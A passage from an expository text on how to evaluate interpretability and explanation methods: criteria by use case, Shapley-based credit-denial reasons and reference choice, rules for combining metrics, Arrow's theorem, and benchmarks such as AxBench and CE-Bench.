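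The table compares these uses, with separate rows for editing and steering. A dagger (†) marks entries based on priorities or rules that Liao and colleagues, the CFPB or *Understanding AI from the Inside* give for that use. The other entries are inferences.

| Use | Criteria needed together | What can be relaxed | Costliest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden behaviour | High recall†; leads that can be tested | Faithfulness of each lead; plausibility; minimality | Missing the behaviour |
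| Arguing that a behaviour is absent | Completeness†; faithfulness†; a search known to detect similar behaviours | Minimality; plausibility | A false all-clear |
| Editing a model | Necessity; few side effects†; an effect that lasts on new inputs† | Sufficiency; plausibility | Believing that a dangerous capability is gone when it is not |
| Steering a model | A measured effect on the output; few side effects†; an effect that lasts on new inputs | Necessity; accurate descriptions of when features fire | A loss of control that nobody notices |
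| Monitoring a deployed model | Few misses; few false alarms; robustness†; low cost† | Completeness; minimality; a causal role for the signal | A miss that nobody notices |
| Human review of one decision | Faithfulness†; ease of understanding†; openness about uncertainty and limits† | Completeness†; stability† | Approving a wrong decision because the explanation is convincing |
| Reasons required by law | Accuracy about the factors scored†; every principal reason†; a short list† | Plausibility†; an account of how each factor counted† | Giving a reason that was not the basis of the decision |

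### How one bank proposed to explain credit denials

Even when the law requires accuracy, it may not determine which reasons are the accurate ones. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for choosing reasons. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

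1. Convert the model's predicted probability of default, p, into log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. A higher value means a riskier applicant.
2. Choose a reference, which is a real or made-up applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, such as late payments and length of credit history.
4. Give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

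With two factors, the first one's share is

E₁ = ½{[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]}

where f is the score, D₁ and D₂ are the declined applicant's values, and A₁ and A₂ are the reference's values. This is the effect of changing the first factor, averaged over the two possible values of the second. With more factors, the method averages over every order in which they could change. It is called Baseline Shapley, and the shares always add up to the full difference.

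### The choice of reference

Nair and colleagues' procedure works with any reference. They discuss using near-maximum values of each factor, typical values such as the median, or the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant. The choice of reference can change the reasons given. Suppose late payments add 3 points to an applicant's risk score and a short credit history adds 2. If applicants who barely pass average 2 points for late payments and 0.5 for short history, this applicant exceeds them by 1 and 1.5 points, so the short history is the main reason. Compared with an ideal applicant who has 0 on both, the differences are 3 and 2, so late payments are the main reason.

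Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval boundary. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and applicants need to know how they fell short of the standard rather than how they differ from an ideal customer. One of the CFPB's two example methods also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the legal support is not decisive. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference near the boundary, but their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

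Even when the reference group is near the approval boundary, the way its members are chosen can change the explanation. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested two ways of choosing 50 near-passing applicants to compare with each simulated applicant whom a model had declined. (Agus Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper.) One method chose them at random, and the other chose those the model's decision trees treated as most similar to the declined applicant. Switching methods changed the main reason for 32% of declined applicants, while replacing the model with the true risk formula used in the simulation changed it for only about 7%.

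The table shows one applicant, who had a serious late payment and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was especially large.

| | Random near-passing applicants | Similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revolving credit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Share with a payment at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
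| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total difference in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The applicant's credit use matched the random group's average, so late payments explained the difference. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so credit use became the main reason. Both calculations describe the model accurately, so a faithfulness test of the arithmetic could not distinguish between them. The CFPB accepts other methods only if their results are "substantially similar" to those of its examples. A method that changes the main reason for a third of applicants might not qualify, but the CFPB's interpretation does not specify how similar the results must be.

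Sudjianto and Burakov's method also treats credit limit, balance and percentage of credit used as a single factor, because changing one without the others could produce an impossible combination. But the combined result does not show which of the three the notice should name.

### Factors that act together

Shanklin and colleagues also leave open how to treat factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

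| Factor | Share under Baseline Shapley | Improvement from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A notice that gives four reasons would avoid this problem for this applicant, but not for one with many more factors.

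Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would improve the score can miss factors that matter. Suppose the model adds 4 points if an applicant has a short credit history, high credit use or both, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one would not change the score, so both factors would get 0 and the notice might mention neither. Leaving them out could conflict with the CFPB's rule that a lender must disclose every principal reason, though the rule does not define how much a factor must contribute to count as one. Baseline Shapley would instead give each factor 2 points.

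Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes do not settle how to divide joint effects. Dividing them avoids counting the same effect twice, but it can hide the change that would help the applicant most. A lender that uses the Wells Fargo ranking would need to explain why avoiding double counting should decide which reasons applicants see.

### Choosing a metric without choosing the answer

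If the right metric depends on the use, a developer can claim that its use requires the metric with the best score. This could be easy with the four-feature model discussed earlier, because each of the three attributions ranked first on a different metric. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier warnings that ambiguity lets providers choose explanations that are hard to contest. For example, a lender could calculate reasons using several permissible references and send applicants the ones they are least likely to dispute.

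Researchers can choose their criteria before anyone sees the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends defining the behaviour and the criteria for success first, then choosing baselines and running the method with several settings. Researchers should then report faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal effects and usefulness to people, including unfavourable results. Shanklin and colleagues add that evaluators should publish their reasons for choosing a metric so that others can challenge them.

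Fixing the metric in advance is not enough, because developers often know from experience which metrics favour their tools. A company could commit to a description score before testing a monitor and still avoid measuring how often the monitor misses harmful requests. The published justification for the metric matters more, because an outsider can object that a monitor should miss few harmful requests and that a description score barely tests for this. Having an auditor or regulator choose the metric would be safer still.

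Requiring one metric for every use would prevent this kind of selection, but that metric would be wrong for some uses, and developers could still learn to raise the score without improving their explanations. In the credit case, a lender could instead commit to a reference before scoring any applicants and tell its regulator how often using another permissible reference would change the main reason.

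## Combining the criteria into one score

Even for a single use, evaluators usually care about several criteria. If one method gives more faithful explanations and another gives smaller ones, evaluators must combine the scores to choose between them. The many rules for doing this can produce different winners from the same scores.

### Rules and their assumptions

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It assumes that a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another at a fixed rate.
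- The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It stays close to the lowest score, so a strength makes up for only part of a weakness.
- The worst-score rule ranks each method by its lowest score and ignores the rest.
- Minimum thresholds reject any method that falls below a set level on any criterion. A near miss counts the same as a complete failure.
- Rank voting treats each criterion as a voter. In a Borda count, a method gets one point for every method below it in a criterion's ranking (and half a point for a tie). Only the order matters, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.
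- The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method beats, where beating means being better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. This needs no exchange rate between criteria, but it often leaves several methods.

Criteria often have different ranges, so evaluators may rescale them before adding. Min-max scaling gives 0 to the lowest score in the comparison and 1 to the highest:

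scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose an evaluator compares methods A, B and C in this way with equal weights, then adds a fourth method, D.

| Method | Faithfulness | Minimality | Scaled sum, A–C only | Scaled sum with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1 + 0.625 = 1.625 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
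| D | 0.7 | 0.0 | – | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

B wins at first, but adding D makes A the winner, even though A and B haven't changed and D is no better than B on either criterion. D's minimality of 0 doubles the range of that criterion, which halves the value of B's lead on it from 0.75 to 0.375, while A's lead on faithfulness is still worth 0.5. A developer could exploit this by adding a weak competitor to the comparison.

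The other rules give these results for the same scores:

| Rule | Winner among A–C | Winner with D |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of unscaled scores | B (1.5 to 1.4) | B |
| Harmonic mean | B (0.75 to 0.64) | B |
| Worst score | B (0.7 to 0.5) | B |
| At least 0.6 on both | B | B |
| At least 0.8 on faithfulness and 0.4 on minimality | A | A |
| Borda count | Tie (3 to 3) | A (5 to 4.5) |
| Pareto front | A and B | A and B |

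Fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents the reversal. The circuit faithfulness score, for example, has the empty circuit at one end and the full model at the other.

A weighted sum can also fail to select a balanced method on the Pareto front, whatever the weights. Suppose three methods score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). All three are on the Pareto front, but with weights that add up to 1, the balanced method always scores 0.45 and one of the others scores at least 0.5. The worst-score rule would choose the balanced method.

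### Three composites in use

The steering score used in the comparison of 90 SAEs comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for controlling what language models write. For ratings from 0 to 2 on concept, instruction and fluency, the score is

steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and is 0 if any rating is 0. Suppose one output gets ratings of 2, 2 and 0, and another gets 1 on everything. The ordinary average favours the unreadable output, by 1.33 to 1, while the harmonic mean gives it 0 and the other 1. This suits steering, because a strong push can fill the text with the concept and ruin the writing.

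The veto depends on where the scale starts. If the judge numbered the same three grades 1 to 3, the unreadable output would get 3, 3 and 1, and its harmonic mean would be 1.8 instead of 0. The harmonic mean should therefore be used only with a scale on which 0 means worthless.

A combined score also hides why a method scored low. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were not competitive with simpler steering methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It plots the concept ratings separately from the combined ones, so readers can check whether a method fails to express the concept or expresses it but lowers the other two ratings.

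In AxBench, the judges' ratings have equal weight. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, instead chose a weight by fitting their score to an existing one. They wanted to score SAEs without a language-model judge, so they collected 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, with both stories in a pair about the same subject. Their score is

score = C + I − 0.25 × S

C is the largest difference in any feature's average activation between the two stories. I is the largest departure of any feature from its usual activity across all the pairs. S is a sparsity penalty, which seems to grow with the number of active features.

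To set the weight of S, they compared their rankings of 48 SAEs with SAEBench's description scores.

| Formula | Pairs of SAEs in the same order as SAEBench |
|---|---|
| C + I | 70.1% |
| C + I − S | 75.5% |
| C + I − 0.25 × S | 77.3% |

Ignoring ties, 77.3% agreement corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.55. Gulko and colleagues appear to have chosen the weight and measured the agreement on the same SAEs, which would make the agreement look slightly better than it is. The larger problem is that a weight of 0.25 isn't evidence that sparsity is a quarter as valuable as C or I, although it makes the formula a better substitute for the description score. Description scores depend only on when a feature fires, so tuning a formula to match them provides no evidence about what the feature does. C and I also use only the most responsive feature for each pair of stories, so an SAE can score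 well on both with one good feature per pair and thousands of poor ones.

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine the explanations themselves as well as their scores. Their method has four steps:

1. Three attribution methods (LIME, SHAP and Anchor) each rank the features behind one prediction.
2. The researchers score each ranking on faithfulness, stability and complexity.
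3. A decision rule turns each method's three scores into a weight.
4. A voting rule merges the three rankings of features, giving more influence to methods with higher weights.

They tried eight decision rules and three voting rules, and recommend TOPSIS for the weights and a weighted sum for the merger. TOPSIS imagines an ideal method with the best score in the comparison on every criterion and an anti-ideal method with the worst. A method's weight is

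closeness = distance from anti-ideal / (distance from ideal + distance from anti-ideal)

The ideal and anti-ideal depend on which methods are compared, as the minimum and maximum do in min-max scaling. In the earlier example, TOPSIS with equal weights ranks B first both with and without D, but adding D raises A's closeness from 0.53 to 0.66 and B's from 0.72 to 0.85.

Merging rankings by weighted points can produce an explanation that none of the methods gave. A feature gets 1 point for first place, 1/4 for second and 1/9 for third, multiplied by the method's weight. Suppose a method with weight 0.6 ranks three features a, b, c, and one with weight 0.4 ranks them c, b, a. The totals are 0.64 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.47 for c, so b comes last although both methods put it second. If the two rankings represent different claims about the model, the merged ranking may not represent either one.

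Chatterjee and colleagues therefore score the merged ranking again. They mainly want it to avoid the worst result on any metric. This is a weak requirement, because a merged ranking will often score between the originals, and it can still be unfaithful if all three original explanations are.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Ranking methods by vote avoids the problem of different scales. One obvious rule is to prefer whichever method is better on most criteria. But suppose three criteria rank methods X, Y and Z as follows:

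| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | X | Y | Z |
| Minimality | Y | Z | X |
| Plausibility | Z | X | Y |

Method X beats Y on faithfulness and plausibility, Y beats Z on faithfulness and minimality, and Z beats X on minimality and plausibility. Each method loses to another on two of the three criteria, so majority rule gives no overall ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every voting rule of this kind has some such fault. Stated for criteria instead of voters, his conditions are:

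- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives an overall ranking however the criteria rank the options.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every criterion ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each criterion orders X and Y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion always gets its way when it prefers one option to another.

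With three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can satisfy all four conditions. Majority rule fails to produce a ranking, and the Borda count breaks independence because D changed the result for A and B. Using faithfulness first and the other criteria only to break ties makes faithfulness a dictator.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to scientists choosing between theories. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists can reasonably disagree because there are many acceptable ways to weigh accuracy, simplicity, scope and other virtues, but if Arrow's conditions apply, none of them is acceptable. Okasha considered letting accuracy always decide, but noted that real data contain noise, so choosing the theory with the best fit leads scientists to theories that fit the errors. Similarly, always choosing the most faithful explanation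 would favour the model's own weights, which people can't read.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objected that unrestricted domain is unreasonable for theories. New data can change how theories rank on accuracy, but their simplicity is fixed, which means many combinations of rankings can never occur. In Morreau's example of seven theories and two criteria, unrestricted domain would require a rule to handle over 2.2 billion combinations, but at most 511 can occur because only 511 sets of data are possible.

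In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepted the criticism but not that it removed the threat, because similar impossibility results hold for some restricted domains. The economist John Weymark found a rule that satisfies the other three conditions when there are two criteria, one of them is fixed, and neither has ties. But he also showed that among any three options, a single criterion decides the order of at least one pair. Morreau proves a version of Arrow's theorem for domains that are varied in a different way, and leaves open whether real science has such domains.

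For explanations, the objection is strongest when someone chooses among finished circuits, whose sizes are fixed. A leaderboard ranks methods that produce new circuits for every model and task. How those methods rank on minimality can change between tasks, so a leaderboard's rule has to handle many more combinations.

### Are faithfulness and plausibility comparable?

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only the order of the options on each criterion. The economist Amartya Sen showed that reasonable rules exist if scores can be compared across criteria. Knowing the size of the gaps between options within each criterion is not enough by itself.

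When the unscaled scores are added, explanation B beats explanation A by 1.5 to 1.4. If the evaluator measured faithfulness out of 2 instead of 1, A would win by 2.3 to 2.2. An evaluator who adds the scores therefore needs a reason to count a point of faithfulness as equal to a point of minimality.

Multiplying requires less. B beats A by 0.56 to 0.45, and doubling every faithfulness score doubles both products, so the order stays the same. Okasha points out that the criteria don't need to share a scale, as long as each has a true zero and no negative values. Percentage changes can then be compared across criteria, such as a 10% loss on one against a 15% gain on another. Bayesian statistics similarly ranks hypotheses by multiplying their prior probability by how well they predict the data.

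This escape brings back Kuhn's problem, because many rules now satisfy the conditions. For example, squaring faithfulness before multiplying the scores would also satisfy them, but it would give faithfulness more influence.

Faithfulness and size can sometimes be measured in the same unit. For example, one could add the bits needed to write down an explanation to the bits needed to correct its wrong predictions. There is no obvious way to express plausibility in that unit. Token F1 has a true zero, but there is no natural way to equate a gain of 0.1 with a particular change in a circuit's performance. People's ratings are even harder to compare because a scale from 1 to 7 has no true zero.

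Even two people's ratings on the same criterion may not be comparable. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021), in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*, note that averaging ratings satisfies Arrow's conditions but assumes all judges use the same scale. They studied a student paper competition in which the scores from 0 to 10 had written definitions. Two judges ranked the same paper first among those they had read, but one gave its contribution to the field a 9 and the other gave it a 4.5.

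A more basic objection to trading plausibility against faithfulness is that more plausibility isn't always better. Suppose one explanation scores 0.10 on faithfulness and 0.2 on plausibility, and another scores 0.15 and 0.9. The second scores higher on both, so any rule that satisfies weak Pareto must prefer it. But both are mostly false, and the second is much more likely to convince a judge or doctor who relies on it. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this danger, and no choice of weights removes it. A minimum threshold for faithfulness would reject both explanations before their plausibility was considered.

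### One number or a profile

Some tasks do require a single number. A developer who can deploy only one tool has to choose, and training an SAE requires a single quantity to minimise. According to Wang and colleagues, the standard quantity is

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × total feature activation

so every SAE trained this way already embodies a weighted sum. The weight λ sets how much error the training accepts in return for less activation. Researchers can train SAEs with several values of λ and compare the results, which reveals the trade-off that a single value would hide.

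Leaderboards also use one number, usually an average, because readers want to see quickly which system is best. But the rule for combining scores can change the order considerably. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied different rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two leaderboards that test language models on many tasks. On GLUE, Kendall's tau between the ranking by average and the Borda ranking was only 0.41, and the human baseline rose by up to 13 places under some rules. On SuperGLUE, three of the seven alternative rules produced a different winner from the average.

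These leaderboards rank models, not explanations, but they combine scores by the same rules. Rofin and colleagues also started with two random GLUE systems and added the others one at a time. These additions affected the original pair's ranking about eight times on average with the Borda count, and never with the plain average. The plain average avoids this by treating a point on every task as equally valuable, which is questionable when the tasks use different metrics.

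The main alternative is to publish a profile, with a separate result for each criterion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes one with five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the named components account for? | Share of prompts on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
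| Stability | Do the findings survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases? | (highest result − lowest result) / average result across settings |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Share of performance lost when the components are ablated |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | People's accuracy at predicting the model with the explanation, minus their accuracy without it |

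The survey says that no dimension is enough alone and that a strong method should do well on all five. It doesn't provide a rule for choosing between a method that is better on three dimensions and one that is better on the other two.

The survey also lists limits of the framework. Other metrics could be equally valid, and thresholds, such as the one for a meaningful effect, may have no theoretical basis. Testing all five dimensions is expensive, especially the one that needs human participants. Results depend on the task, since a method that explains factual recall well may do badly on reasoning.

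The profile has no separate dimension for minimality, so an explanation that named the whole network could do very well on completeness, necessity and sufficiency. The problem would show up only in its specificity and human interpretability. A profile also contains composites, since causal validity covers three properties that can conflict and most of the metrics are averages over prompts. Some metrics are also ratios, which a near-zero denominator can distort, as happened with the IOI circuit. The survey points to a recent alternative that keeps one of these ratios between 0 and 1.

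Researchers can compare profiles without forcing the methods into a single order. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compared three training algorithms on eight tasks by speed and final performance. On each task, they ranked one algorithm above another only if it was better on one criterion and no worse on the other, and otherwise called the two incomparable. They then identified the most and least typical of the eight partial rankings. The least typical came from a model trained on *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm beat two improved versions of it. An average over the tasks would have hidden this exception. The same approach could show whether an explanation method's advantage holds across models or comes from one unusual case.

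Partial rankings usually rule out fewer methods as criteria are added. If ten methods had unrelated scores, the Pareto front would contain about three of them on average with two criteria, but about eight with five. To narrow the choice further, a developer could set thresholds based on the intended use. These are often easier to justify than weights, because a reviewer can ask what would go wrong below each one. For a monitor, the developer could reject every method that misses more than an agreed share of harmful requests, then choose the cheapest of the rest.
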